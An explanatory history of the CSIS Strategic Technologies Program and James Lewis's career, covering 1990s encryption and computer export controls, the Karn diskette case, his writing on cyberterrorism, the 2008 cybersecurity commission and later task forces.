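# The CSIS Strategic Technologies Program and James Lewis's Directorship

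## What is CSIS, and what did James Lewis do before he joined it?

The Strategic Technologies Program is a research unit of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a nonprofit policy research organization in Washington. Its scholars study cybersecurity, telecommunications, digital regulation and emerging technology. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat and Commerce Department export-control official, directed it for most of the time between about 2001 and January 2025.

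CSIS began in 1962 as part of Georgetown University. It became independent of the university in 1987, with its own board of trustees. John Hamre became its president in January 2000, directly after serving as deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-highest post.

CSIS divides its research among programs, each with a subject, a director and a staff. The Strategic Technologies Program is part of a larger grouping, the Economic Security and Technology Department, which CSIS created in 2024. A chair at CSIS is usually a title for one scholar, although a few, such as the Korea Chair, have their own research staffs. Lewis was already directing the program when CSIS (2023) gave him the Pritzker Chair in April of that year. That chair is a personal title and honors Thomas J. Pritzker, the chairman of the trustees.

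### From the Foreign Service to the Commerce Department

Lewis received his doctorate from the University of Chicago in 1984, according to *Dr. James A. Lewis*, an undated biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission whose latest entries are from 2004. The commission, which advises Congress, also has the fullest list of his government posts. The evidence for his years as a diplomat consists of biographies like this one, which institutions published long after the events and which name operations and negotiations without dating them.

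According to the commission, Lewis was a political adviser to U.S. Southern Command for Just Cause, the American invasion of Panama in December 1989. He had the same role at U.S. Central Command for Desert Shield, the deployment to Saudi Arabia that followed Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in August 1990. A political adviser is a diplomat who advises a military commander on the foreign-policy side of an operation. The U.S. Naval Academy's *Dr. James Lewis, Distinguished Visiting Professor of Cyber Studies* says only that he "was assigned to" the two commands, which could also describe a more junior posting. Both biographies also list time with the U.S. Central American Task Force.

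Lewis took part in negotiations on military basing in Southeast Asia and in the Cambodia peace process, which led to the Paris settlement of October 1991. He also took part in the five-power talks on arms transfers, in which the permanent members of the UN Security Council discussed restraint in weapons sales after the Gulf War. None of the biographies describes his role in these talks.

The commission also credits him with redrafting the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules for exporting weapons, in 1993. If this is correct, that was when he turned from diplomacy to export control. By August 1997 he was director of the Office of Strategic Trade and Foreign Policy Controls at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration. His name appears in government documents from then until October 2000.

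### How dual-use controls worked

The United States ran two export licensing systems in the 1990s. The State Department licensed munitions, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) licensed dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Diffie and Landau (2000) explained in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* why the difference mattered to companies. A munitions exporter needed an individually approved license for a specific product and customer, and State could refuse it even if the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere. Commerce controlled broader categories of product by destination and took foreign availability into account. Armies also use ordinary goods such as trucks and copying machines, so blocking every sale with a possible military use would have left little trade.

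An exporter began with the Commerce Control List, which sorted goods into ten categories and gave each controlled item a classification number. A company unsure of the number could ask the Bureau to classify its product. The number and the destination determined whether the sale needed a license. Some sales qualified for a "license exception", a standing permission with conditions, and the Bureau reviewed applications for the rest with other agencies.

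The Export Administration Act, the legal basis for the export control system, expired in August 1994. The president kept the regulations in force by declaring an emergency under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and renewed the declaration every year. Philip Karn, whose case is discussed below, later challenged the controls on this ground.

Much of the Bureau's work on computers was raising speed limits to keep up with the market. It measured machines in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and placed countries in tiers. Tier 1 held close allies such as Japan and Germany, Tier 2 covered much of Latin America, Africa and Asia, and Tier 3 included China, India, Israel and Russia. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), published that October, raised the limit for computers shipped without a license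 from 33,000 to 45,000 MTOPS for Tier 2 and from 20,000 to 28,000 for Tier 3. It also dropped the stricter treatment of military buyers in Tier 3. Officials had based that treatment on the difference between four-processor and eight-processor machines, but they now judged that better chips and boards, sold worldwide, had erased the difference.

A 1998 defense law required exporters to notify the government before selling computers above a set speed to Tier 3 countries. Any change to this threshold could take effect only 180 days after a report to Congress, so it stayed at 12,500 MTOPS until February 2001.

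Lewis was the public contact for this rule. That does not prove he wrote it, but he ran the responsible office, so the commission's claim that he was responsible for numerous regulations on high-performance computing is easy to believe. He returned to the subject in a 2001 report at CSIS. The commission also credits him with satellite regulations, and CSIS credits him with policy on commercial remote sensing, the business of selling images of the earth from space, but neither identifies a particular rule.

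### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Export controls do little if other countries sell the same goods. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through a committee called CoCom. In January 2001, the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* reported that CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, had 33 members. Members agree on lists of munitions and dual-use goods, then each government writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions.

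In the Experts Group, members work out the technical content of those lists, such as how fast a computer or how long an encryption key must be before controls apply. The head of a delegation proposes adding entries or loosening existing ones and negotiates the wording. Since the arrangement works by consensus, any member can block a change.

Until December 1998, Wassenaar's rules left mass-market encryption software free of controls, whatever its strength. That month the members replaced this exemption with a Cryptography Note, which freed mass-market hardware and software with keys of up to 64 bits and called for review of anything stronger. Each extra bit doubles the work of guessing the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Lewis's office handled the American side. The encryption rule of January 2000, for which he was again the contact, added the note to US regulations.

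Both the commission and the U.S. Naval Academy state that Lewis led the US delegation to the Experts Group. *James Andrew Lewis*, his current CSIS staff biography, goes further and says he "helped create" the arrangement. In its 2023 announcement, CSIS wrote only that he "participated in" the negotiations. That wording is safer, because leading a delegation to the Experts Group is work on the lists and would not by itself make someone a founder. The 2023 announcement also mistakenly places his advice to the United Nations on cybersecurity before his time at CSIS, while the Naval Academy dates his work for the UN expert groups to 2010 and later.

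### Philip Karn's diskette

Encryption was the most contested and best documented part of Lewis's job. The government wanted to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands because the National Security Agency (NSA) gathers intelligence by intercepting foreign communications. Software companies objected that foreign competitors would take the sales. Until the end of 1996, nearly all encryption counted as a munition. President Clinton then moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, but he excluded it from two of Commerce's usual allowances, for publicly available software and for goods available abroad. State Department staff moved to Commerce with the work, and Diffie and Landau recalled a sense that the change would be more of form than of substance.

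Karn, a network engineer at Qualcomm acting on his own behalf, had by then been testing the rules for almost three years. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contains the source code of several encryption programs. State replied that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a floppy disk with the same code, and State ruled that the disk was a munition. He sued, and lost in March 1996. While his appeal was pending, the transfer to Commerce put the disk under a different law, and the appeals court sent the case back. In July 1997 Karn's lawyers asked the Bureau to classify the disk under the new rules.

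Lewis signed the reply on August 22, 1997. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Commodity Classification Request for Contents of Computer Diskette* (1997) classified the disk under 5D002, the number for controlled encryption software, so it needed a license for every destination except Canada. Karn had objected that the same code was already circulating worldwide in print. Lewis answered that the regulations expressly treat printed and electronic code differently, and that anyone could easily compile and run the code on the disk. Karn had also pointed out that the code was on the Internet. Lewis answered that public availability made no difference, because the president's order had Commerce control encryption software for what it can do, whatever its value as information. The order also ruled out availability abroad as a consideration.

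Karn had also asked for a license to export the disk anywhere if his other requests failed. Lewis told him that he had filed the wrong form and could apply for a license separately. In response to Karn's constitutional arguments, Lewis wrote that the rules satisfied the Constitution and cited the 1996 ruling against Karn.

Karn's disk also contained three programs, MD5, N-HASH and SHS, that compute a short fingerprint of a file and do not scramble messages. By themselves, these were not on the control list. The classification depended on whether a program could keep a message secret, not how well, so the eleven controlled programs included Enigma, named after the German cipher machine of the Second World War, and Vigenère, a sixteenth-century cipher, as well as DES, then the federal encryption standard.

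The appeal went to William Reinsch, the under secretary who headed the Bureau of Export Administration and later joined CSIS. Reinsch rejected it on November 17, 1997. In the Bureau's *Appeal of Commodity Classification G007075* (1997), he wrote that Karn did not dispute that the regulations covered the disk, but was asking the Bureau to rewrite them, which the appeals procedure did not allow. Reinsch still defended treating source code on disk differently from source code on paper. A computer can turn electronic source code into a working program in seconds, he wrote, whereas someone starting from a book must first type or scan the text and then find the errors.

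Karn himself had scanned the book's listing for Triple DES, a stronger form of the federal standard, and had to correct errors five times before it worked. The last correction took an hour's search. The Justice Department's brief of March 1998, the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, cited this as proof that the distinction was rational. The experiment showed that a disk is more convenient, but also that a competent programmer could get from the book to working encryption, which the government did not deny. Foreign intelligence services have plenty of competent programmers, so the rule was a weak barrier to the people the NSA worried about. The government's better argument was that courts should not second-guess the president on national security.

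Karn's lawyers at Venable (1998) also challenged the emergency declaration. They argued that the emergency-powers law applies to threats that come at least substantially from outside the United States, and that the only event behind this declaration was Congress's failure to renew the Export Administration Act. In February 1999, Judge Louis Oberdorfer granted Karn an evidentiary hearing over the government's opposition, according to Karn's chronology of the case.

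The government changed the rules before the court settled these questions. On January 14, 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) freed publicly available encryption source code from prior review. An exporter only had to send the Bureau the code or its Internet address by the time of export. Karn let the court dismiss his case as moot and wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

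Lewis then explained the new rule to Daniel Bernstein, a professor who had brought his own constitutional challenge. Bernstein's lawyer, Cindy Cohn, had conveyed his concern that the regulations still hindered his work. In a letter of February 17 signed by Lewis, the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) told Cohn that Bernstein could post his code without a license and did not have to check who downloaded it. Lewis wrote that paper and electronic code remained legally distinct, but that the distinction now had "little or no practical effect" on Bernstein's activities. He maintained that the regulations had always been constitutional.

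The two letters show Lewis applying opposite policies within thirty months, each time carrying out decisions the White House had announced. They do not show whether he argued for the change inside the government. The commission credits him with "the 1999 and 2000 regulations liberalizing U.S. controls on encryption products", and he was the contact for the Bureau of Export Administration's encryption rule of December 31, 1998, and for both rules of 2000. He therefore probably played a leading part in the drafting.

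The second rule of 2000, also titled *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), took effect on October 19. The Bureau eased exports to 23 countries to match a recent European Union change, so that American firms would not lose sales. Lewis was still director of the Office of Strategic Trade. The Bureau of Export Administration (2001) raised its computer limits again on January 19, 2001, the day before the Clinton administration ended, and the contact for that rule was his colleague Tanya Hodge Mottley.

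## How did CSIS come to have a technology program?

CSIS worked on computers and security for several years before it had a program for the subject. In the late 1990s its Global Organized Crime Project ran a task force on information warfare, the use of computer attacks against a country's military and civilian systems. William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, chaired the project, and the journalist Arnaud de Borchgrave directed it. According to CSIS's *Information Warfare/Information Assurance*, the task force had more than forty members, including officials from the FBI, the Secret Service and the Joint Chiefs of Staff and employees of America Online and Unisys. Lewis was still at the Commerce Department and was not a member.

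The group published its report, *Cybercrime, Cyberterrorism, Cyberwarfare*, subtitled "Averting an Electronic Waterloo", in December 1998. The group considered cyberattacks as great a threat as other weapons of mass destruction, according to Government Executive's *Report warns of U.S. information security weakness*. It wrote that more than twenty countries had already broken into American systems. When the Defense Information Systems Agency launched 38,000 test attacks on its own computers, only four percent of the people in charge noticed. Pentagon specialists estimated at the time that thirty computer experts with $10 million could disrupt or shut down power grids and air traffic control.

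*Cybercrime Cyberterrorism Cyberwarfare* (1998) called on the president to order a full review of federal policy, set rules for America's own use of cyberattacks, and define which agencies protected which systems. Break-ins and failed tests were good evidence of poor security but much weaker evidence that an attacker could keep a power grid down. According to the Justice Department's abstract, the authors expected little hard evidence of a strategic threat even if one existed, which made their warning difficult to check.

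De Borchgrave and Frank Cilluffo, who had directed the task force, then led the cyber part of an 18-month CSIS study of homeland defense. The study had four working groups, each with more than twenty officials from government and business, according to CSIS's *Cyber Threats of the Future*. The cyber group judged security insufficient in both government and business, and asked the government to give companies incentives to protect their own systems. Daniel Gouré, the deputy director of CSIS's International Security Program, co-wrote the study's executive summary, *Defending America in the 21st Century*. He was also the first director of a commission for which Lewis did some of his earliest work at CSIS.

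### The commission on computer exports

CSIS announced the Commission on Technology Security in the 21st Century on June 15, 2000, in the press release *Technology Export Controls* (2000). Its four co-chairs were Admiral William Owens, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Joseph Nye, dean of Harvard's Kennedy School of Government; James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense and of energy; and James Woolsey, a former CIA director. Its members included Senators John Warner and Jeff Bingaman; Representatives Ellen Tauscher, Adam Smith and Lindsey Graham; Craig Barrett, the chief executive of Intel; and Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a vice president of IBM.

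CSIS meant to finish the first report, on export controls for information technology, in time for the next president's transition team. But it released *Computer Exports and National Security in a Global Era* on Capitol Hill on June 8, 2001, more than four months after the inauguration. Washington Technology's *Study: Discard Export Controls On Computer Hardware* identified Lewis as the project director and author, although booksellers' listings for *Computer Exports and National Security* credit Owens, Schlesinger and Woolsey. Lewis recommended abolishing the limits on computer exports that his office at Commerce had administered.

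The commission's argument began with MTOPS, which rates one machine at a time. By 2001 a buyer could link many ordinary computers, each slow enough to export without a license, into a cluster that worked as a single unit. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006) quotes the commission's conclusion: "Neither MTOPS nor any other parameter constitutes an adequate measure of system performance." The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, and the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, had also recently called for dropping MTOPS. Both offered technical replacements, but the commission thought none would work.

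The commission also doubted that weapons designers needed especially fast computers. Engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. The limits that the Clinton administration set in January 2001 let companies ship to China, without an individual license, machines almost ninety times as fast. The commission thought specialized software was scarcer than fast computers. "You can't develop a next-generation military fighter with commercial code," Hamre told Washington Technology. The commission therefore asked the Defense Department to protect military software and databases, partly through munitions controls. It also wanted the armed forces to adopt commercial technology faster, starting with five "quick start" programs.

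Warner did not accept the result. In a letter of May 23, which CSIS included with the report, he and Senator Fred Thompson agreed that the armed forces should use more information technology and use it sooner. But they warned that ending hardware controls completely might give potential adversaries "the ability to match our capabilities".

The senators' concern was reasonable for countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. As McLoughlin and Fergusson explained, simulating a nuclear explosion requires codes and data from real tests, so a fast computer alone is of little use to a country that has never tested a weapon. China and Russia had tested weapons, so more computing power could replace some of their tests and hide their progress. A Russian weapons laboratory reportedly evaded American licensing to get 16 IBM computers, and in 1997 investigators found a Sun Microsystems machine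 at a Chinese military research institute. Both institutions evidently wanted American hardware, and the controls had not stopped them from getting it, although American pressure later got the machines removed.

The computer industry welcomed the report. The Computer Coalition for Responsible Exporters (CCRE), an alliance of 16 companies and trade associations, endorsed ending performance limits on commercial hardware and tightening controls on military software. Intel and IBM had seats on the commission, so this support was hardly independent. CCRE's *What Experts Are Saying About Export Controls & National Security* quoted a more independent source, William Cohen, Clinton's last defense secretary. Cohen told Congress in January 2001 that the Pentagon had looked for a workable alternative to MTOPS and found none, and that its control over computer hardware was "already largely ineffective".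 Clinton also favored ending the computer controls, so the commission was supporting a view that the outgoing administration already held.

A bill with similar provisions passed the Senate by 85 votes to 14 on September 6, 2001, five days before the September 11 attacks. The House version stalled after two committees amended it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act*. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the special rules for computers that Congress had passed in the 1990s. The Bush administration kept the system but raised its limits, which reached 190,000 MTOPS for countries such as China and Russia in 2002. In 2005 the Wassenaar members replaced MTOPS with a new measure of speed but kept the kind of threshold that the commission had called unworkable.

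### Military exports and basic research

Lewis also worked on the separate licensing system for weapons. On June 4, 2001, CSIS published *Technology and Security in the Twenty-First Century*, the report of its Military Export Control Project, which Lewis wrote with Hamre and Jay Farrar, CSIS's vice president for external relations. They proposed approving whole programs of low-risk exports at once instead of licensing each transaction. They also wanted deadlines for the remaining license decisions, a yearly review of the munitions list, and closer agreement between national and multilateral lists.

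The project drew criticism before it published anything. In *Defense Export "Reforms" Revisited*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Gabelnick (2001) attacked the forthcoming report as a service to the arms industry. CSIS was arguing that slow licensing annoyed allies and drove European arms makers to merge and compete without American partners. Gabelnick answered that American companies had received licenses for $56.8 billion of commercial arms exports to Europe in fiscal years 1996 to 1999, and that Washington had complained during the Kosovo war that European weapons lagged far behind. The license figures are fair evidence against claims of a collapsing market. Gabelnick also wrote that CSIS wanted to eliminate most arms export controls. The published recommendations don't go that far, though CSIS may have softened them after the draft.

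Former defense secretary Harold Brown co-chaired another CSIS group on these questions, the Council on the Future of Technology and Public Policy. Brown wrote to the White House about the effect of export controls on fundamental research, which scientists normally publish. National Security Advisor Condoleezza Rice replied on November 1, 2001, in the *Letter from National Security Advisor to CSIS*. She promised a review of the controls and said that National Security Decision Directive 189 would stay in force in the meantime. Under that Reagan-era directive, the government restricts fundamental research only by classifying it.

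Six days later Lewis defended the same directive before a Senate subcommittee. Under American rules, teaching controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, called a "deemed export". After September 11, some officials wanted to ban foreign students or require licenses for all of them. Lewis said this "would be a fiasco", because intelligence agencies had no information on nearly all the students and so would have nothing to review (Lewis 2001, *Current and Future Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation Threats*). He preferred better screening at the border.

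The council and Lewis's program had very similar names and the same subject, so they were probably connected. But Rice mentioned neither Lewis nor the program, and the council may have been a separate panel with its own staff.

### When the program began

CSIS wrote in 2023 that Lewis had directed the program since 2002. The author note in a catalog entry for the June 2001 book by Hamre and colleagues already lists him as director of the Technology and Public Policy Program, the unit's first name. But the note is undated, and the publisher could have supplied it later. Washington Technology called Lewis only a project director in June 2001, and that November he testified simply as a member of CSIS.

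The earliest firmly dated document that uses the title is Lewis's *Assessing the Risk of Cyber-terrorism, Cyber-war and other Cyber-threats*, a paper for a Tokyo conference on December 10 and 11, 2002. The program existed by then and may have existed eighteen months earlier. Perhaps Lewis's export projects gradually became a standing program, and CSIS later chose 2002 as the starting point. The evidence doesn't support a more precise starting date than about 2001.

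The early agenda went beyond export controls. Between 2002 and 2007 Lewis published on satellites, basic research and radio spectrum, the frequencies that governments divide among broadcasters, telephone companies and the military. He also wrote a study of China's information technology industry. MIT Seminar XXI's *James Lewis Session Overview* describes the common theme as how government policies adjust to technological innovation.

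This work continued the idea of running faster. In *Harnessing Technological Information*, Lewis (2007) told a House subcommittee that technological leadership had supported American military and economic strength for almost seventy years. He expected the American share of innovation to fall as other countries put more effort into science.

### Lewis on cyberterrorism

The Tokyo paper also appeared at CSIS in December 2002 and contradicted much of what Webster's group had published four years earlier. Lewis told Government Computer News that he had spent about a year looking for cases in which hackers had shut down critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems, and was surprised to find none. In a Frontline television interview, *James Lewis*, he complained that computer experts dominated a debate that needed people who understood national security.

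In *Assessing the Risks of Cyber Terrorism, Cyber War and Other Cyber Threats*, Lewis (2002) mainly argued that a country with vulnerable computer networks is not necessarily vulnerable itself. He compared theories of cyberwar with those of early air strategists, who had expected bombing to paralyze industrial societies. After the Second World War, American investigators found that German industrial production had risen for two years under the bombing, and that attackers had to hit the same industries repeatedly to keep them out of action. Lewis argued that a hacker would find repeated attacks difficult because the victim usually fixes the vulnerability after the first one.

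He then proposed that an attack matters to national security only if it does more damage than the failures an economy routinely absorbs. Storms, faults and programming errors already delayed or canceled 15,000 to 20,000 American flights in a normal month. The country had 54,064 separate water systems, and an attacker would have to disrupt several hundred at once and keep them down to gain any strategic advantage. More than 3,000 utilities used a variety of technologies to run the power grid. Hackers had never caused a blackout in the United States, though California's botched deregulation of electricity had led to months of them.

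Webster's task force had written of "weapons of mass disruption", but Lewis called cyberattacks "weapons of mass annoyance". He thought terrorists would prefer explosives because their effects are immediate and frightening, while the public might mistake the disruption from a cyberattack for an ordinary delay. He did take espionage and crime seriously, and suggested that many observers underrated both. He expected an intelligence service that broke into a network to stay quiet and keep collecting information.

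The lack of past attacks is weak evidence about future ones. Lewis's argument from the number and variety of American systems is stronger, though he acknowledged that it applies less to small countries such as Singapore, which have fewer backups. He also expected the risk to grow if more of daily life came to depend on networks, industrial control systems moved onto the Internet, and security did not keep pace. His case on the power grid and air traffic was better than the one from 1998 because he asked how long a disruption would last and how many systems an attacker would need to reach.

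### From computers to advanced chips

Lewis returned to export controls on computers after the United States began restricting chips used for artificial intelligence. He wrote *The End of Export Controls* for CSIS after Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes American chipmaking, and before he gave up the directorship in January 2025.

He advised selling chips to China but withholding the technology for making them. Governments struggle to restrict chip sales because manufacturers produce billions of chips, and buyers can substitute older chips for the newest ones. He believed that the controls on chipmaking equipment, which Washington had coordinated with Japan and the Netherlands, had set China back years. He argued that the limits on chips themselves had only led China to build its own industry faster, through subsidies and espionage. He compared these limits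 to the failed attempt twenty years earlier to keep China from building high-performance computers.

This is largely the position he held in 2001. He testified to the Senate that year that controls work only on "chokepoint" technologies that are not widely available, and only when other suppliers cooperate. Chipmaking equipment meets both conditions, but by his account chips do not meet the first. He changed his mind, however, about the purpose of controls. The 2001 commission wanted to protect military software and slow the spread of weapons, whereas Lewis now described slowing China's civilian chip industry as a good goal.

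The comparison with 2001 has a weakness, because developers of artificial intelligence need large amounts of computing power, whereas the commission could argue that a weapons designer did not need an especially fast computer. Gregory Allen, who directs CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center, made this point in August 2025 about the H20, a chip that Nvidia sells to China. He said that all the best Chinese AI companies say buying H20s would help them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Have Helped Nvidia Stay Ahead of Chinese, Researcher Says* (2025).

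Allen also disputed the idea that American limits had caused China's drive for its own chips. In 2020, before Washington restricted Nvidia's exports, Beijing gave its industry three years to stop using foreign technology. That timing is a serious problem for Lewis's argument, though he could reply that the controls sped up an existing policy. The two agree about equipment. Allen credited the equipment ban, along with the chip limits, with keeping China behind.

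In January 2026 the Commerce Department took a limited step toward the open trade in chips that Lewis recommended. Its new rule permits case-by-case licenses for some previously restricted chips (CNAS 2026). Only two chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, fell under both the rule and an accompanying 25 percent tariff. CNAS, another Washington think tank, took this overlap as a sign that the administration would approve licenses for them.

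## How did cybersecurity become the program's main subject?

In the program's first years, cybersecurity was one of several subjects, along with satellites, radio spectrum and export controls. That changed in August 2007, when CSIS set up the Commission on Cybersecurity for the 44th Presidency and made Lewis its project director. Its advice was for the next president, who would take office in January 2009.

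The commission's main report, *Securing Cyberspace for the 44th Presidency* (2008), listed the departments of Defense, State, Homeland Security and Commerce, along with NASA, among the agencies whose networks foreign intruders had broken into in 2007. Commerce had to take its Bureau of Industry and Security, where Lewis had worked before it was renamed, offline for several months.

CSIS probably established the commission, as its *Commission on Cyber Security for the 44th Presidency* (2008) states, since it housed the project and published its work. Dark Reading's *White House Should Take Lead in Cybersecurity* reported that members of Congress had formed it, and two members of the House did co-chair it. Jim Langevin, a Democrat, led the subcommittee responsible for cybersecurity, and Michael McCaul was its senior Republican. The other co-chairs were Scott Charney, a Microsoft vice president,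 and Harry Raduege, a retired Air Force general who worked for Deloitte.

The members included executives from IBM, Oracle, Cisco, Verizon, AT&T and the antivirus company McAfee, as well as former officials and a few academics. They met formally four times, held more than thirty briefings and divided the detailed work among eight groups. Lewis's biographies list the resulting report among his writings. He ran the project, but the conclusions were the committee's, and its members argued at length over some of them.

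### What the commission recommended

The commission thought the government had prepared for the wrong kind of damage. Officials had expected cyberattacks to open floodgates and crash airplanes, but the actual losses were of information: weapons designs, business plans and government email. Lewis had argued much the same in his 2002 paper on cyberterrorism. But the commission also ranked cybersecurity with weapons of mass destruction and global jihad, whereas Lewis had called cyberattacks "weapons of mass annoyance". The break-ins at federal departments were good evidence of espionage. The commission's claim that companies had lost billions of dollars relied partly on intelligence officials' descriptions of secret evidence, which readers could not check.

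Most of the 25 recommendations depended on the first few, under which the president would declare cyberspace a vital national asset and order a comprehensive strategy to protect it. An assistant to the president would direct a new National Office for Cyberspace, with 10 to 20 staff and the power to review agencies' cybersecurity budgets before they went to the White House budget office.

The commission's model was nonproliferation, a field Lewis knew from his export-control work. The White House sets American policy on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and several departments carry it out. The commission considered giving cybersecurity to one department but found a problem with each. Giving it to the intelligence agencies would raise constitutional questions at home, and giving it to the Pentagon would look like militarizing the Internet. Homeland Security was still organizing itself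 and was no match for foreign militaries and spies. Some members thought any cyber work left there would fail, while others believed the department could improve quickly.

The commission also wanted regulation. The new office would write security standards, and existing regulators would apply them to the industries they already supervised, such as electricity and banking. Companies running critical systems would have to verify the identity of anyone who used them, starting with an in-person check. The government would buy only secure products. It would also spend more on cybersecurity research, which received about $300 million of the $143 billion in federal research spending planned for 2009.

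The commission had more questions than answers about deterrence. A country can't easily threaten an attacker it can't identify. In 2007 attackers had used captured computers around the world, including some in the United States, to flood Estonian networks with traffic. Many people blamed Russia, but the commission saw no proof, and striking back at the machines would have hurt their innocent owners. The commission recommended making networks resilient enough that attacks would achieve little. It also recommended publishing more of the American military doctrine for cyberspace, because a doctrine can't deter attackers who don't know what it says.

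### What the government did

Obama ordered a 60-day review of cybersecurity soon after taking office. When he presented the results on May 29, 2009, he thanked the CSIS commission by name and called digital infrastructure a "strategic national asset" (Obama 2009, *Obama's Remarks on Cybersecurity*). The White House also used the commission's phrase "lead from the White House" in its summary of the review. Others influenced the review too. The Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, advertised in *White House Releases Cyber Space Policy Review* that the reviewers cited it more often than any other organization.

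In June CSIS (2009) published a chart comparing its recommendations with the review. The entry for the National Office for Cyberspace was "No new office," though Obama had announced a weaker office, led by a coordinator on the National Security Staff who ranked below assistant to the president. He took seven months to fill the post, which went to Howard Schmidt. In January 2021 Congress created a Senate-confirmed national cyber director with an office within the Executive Office of the President. This was close to what the commission had proposed twelve years earlier, although a later commission, created by Congress, made the immediate case for it.

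Obama ruled out regulation in the same speech, saying, "My administration will not dictate security standards for private companies." In CSIS's *Cybersecurity Two Years Later* (2011), the commission blamed a belief among Internet companies and some officials that rules would stifle innovation. It argued that weak security also harms innovation, because foreign competitors steal the results of American research. Congress considered bills in 2010 but did not pass them. Obama's executive order of February 2013 used existing regulators, as the commission had suggested, but asked companies to follow a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

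The identity proposal also became voluntary. The commission had wanted mandatory checks for critical infrastructure, but the White House's *Cybersecurity Progress after President Obama's Address* (2010) described a draft strategy under which people could choose to obtain a secure credential for use online. The White House released the final version in April 2011. Six years later, a CSIS task force concluded that the strategy had "achieved little" because few people wanted a product for which commercial alternatives existed. That is a fair criticism of the government's plan, but it doesn't show whether the commission's narrower mandate would have worked, since nobody tried it.

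Official assessments of progress disagreed. In October 2010 the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that agencies had fully carried out 2 of the 24 recommendations in Obama's review and partly carried out the other 22. The following spring, *The Administration's Cybersecurity Accomplishments*, from the White House, announced that all ten of the review's near-term actions were complete or nearly so. The White House was assessing a shorter list, and it judged progress generously, marking the new national strategy "complete" on the grounds that the previous one was still relevant and that officials had updated parts of it.

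### Three more reports, and a claim about the first

CSIS's *Commission on Cybersecurity for the 44th Presidency* (2013) lists three more reports by the commission alongside the original. The most practical, *Twenty Important Controls for Effective Cyber Defense and FISMA Compliance* (August 2009), was a checklist for defending a network, based on attacks that had succeeded. FISMA is the law on the security of federal computer systems. According to Nextgov's *Cybersecurity audit guidelines recommended* (2009), the checklist's drafters came from the Pentagon, Homeland Security, the NSA, the Energy Department's laboratories and the SANS Institute, a training company. An organization could monitor fifteen of the controls automatically but had to carry out the other five by hand. Later versions, now called the CIS Controls after the nonprofit that maintains them, are still widely used. They may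 be the commission's most durable product, although CSIS mainly hosted the work.

*A Human Capital Crisis in Cybersecurity*, by Evans and Reeder, was published in November 2010. It described a shortage of skilled staff and called for more education and stricter certification. The last report, in January 2011, was the progress review quoted above. It credited the Defense Department with the most improvement, chiefly for creating Cyber Command, a single military command for attack and defense. It also argued firmly that the United States was not in a cyberwar. It identified espionage and crime as the main threats and said states would probably avoid destructive attacks because of the likely American response.

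The Bush administration published its *National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace* in February 2003, so one CSIS biography is wrong to call the 2008 report "the first-ever national cybersecurity strategy". Lewis's own commission cited the 2003 strategy in 2011, though it called the strategy "feckless" because it relied on voluntary action by companies. Lewis (2011) told Congress that the government's first major cybersecurity policy was a presidential directive of 1998. A think tank's panel also could not issue a national strategy, and the commission's second recommendation was that the president should have one written. Another CSIS biography claims only that Obama noted the report in his first speech on cybersecurity. This is more accurate, though he mentioned the commission rather than the report.

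### The agenda for the next president

CSIS repeated the exercise for Obama's successor. In 2014 it convened a Cyber Policy Task Force to build on the commission's work, according to CSIS. McCaul returned as a co-chair, joined by Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat; Karen Evans, a former White House technology official; and Sameer Bhalotra, a former White House cybersecurity director. Lewis was again project director. One group met on the East Coast and another on the West, and together they produced 220 recommendations. Their report, *From Awareness to Action*, came out in January 2017, the month Donald Trump took office.

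The task force praised Obama's attention to the subject but thought he had expected too much from the private sector. It also criticized him for bringing in business executives as White House technology officers with neither money nor authority. The program's advice had shifted since 2008, when its commission sought to move leadership out of Homeland Security. The task force still wanted the White House to direct policy, but warned against running programs from there and told the new president either to strengthen Homeland Security or to create a separate cybersecurity agency. In 2018 Congress partly did both by turning the department's cyber office into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which remains inside the department. CSIS had circulated a paper to the task force's members on reorganizing that office, but the department had been seeking the change itself.

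The task force could now draw on experience with deterrence. It judged that indictments and the threat of sanctions had led China to agree in 2015 to stop stealing commercial secrets, while military threats had done little. It therefore wanted a range of penalties short of force that opponents would know about in advance. It advised against letting companies hack back at their attackers, which would be illegal abroad and could provoke retaliation. Other proposals included up to $50 million for "bug bounties", payments to researchers who find software flaws. Members also discussed a new visa category with 25,000 places for foreign specialists. Nobody in either group thought the risks from crime and terrorism justified restricting encryption, an issue Lewis had worked on at Commerce.

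### The UN expert groups

The 2008 commission had little faith in a UN treaty on cyberspace. It expected many countries to sign the treaty and then ignore it, and noted that some of its strongest supporters sheltered cybercriminals. It preferred norms, meaning shared expectations about how states behave. It wanted to begin with American allies and hold talks with Russia and China in a separate forum. Lewis soon had a chance to work on norms at the UN, in its Groups of Governmental Experts. Each group was made up of experts chosen by 15 to 25 governments, always including the United States, Russia and China. A group could publish recommendations only if every member agreed.

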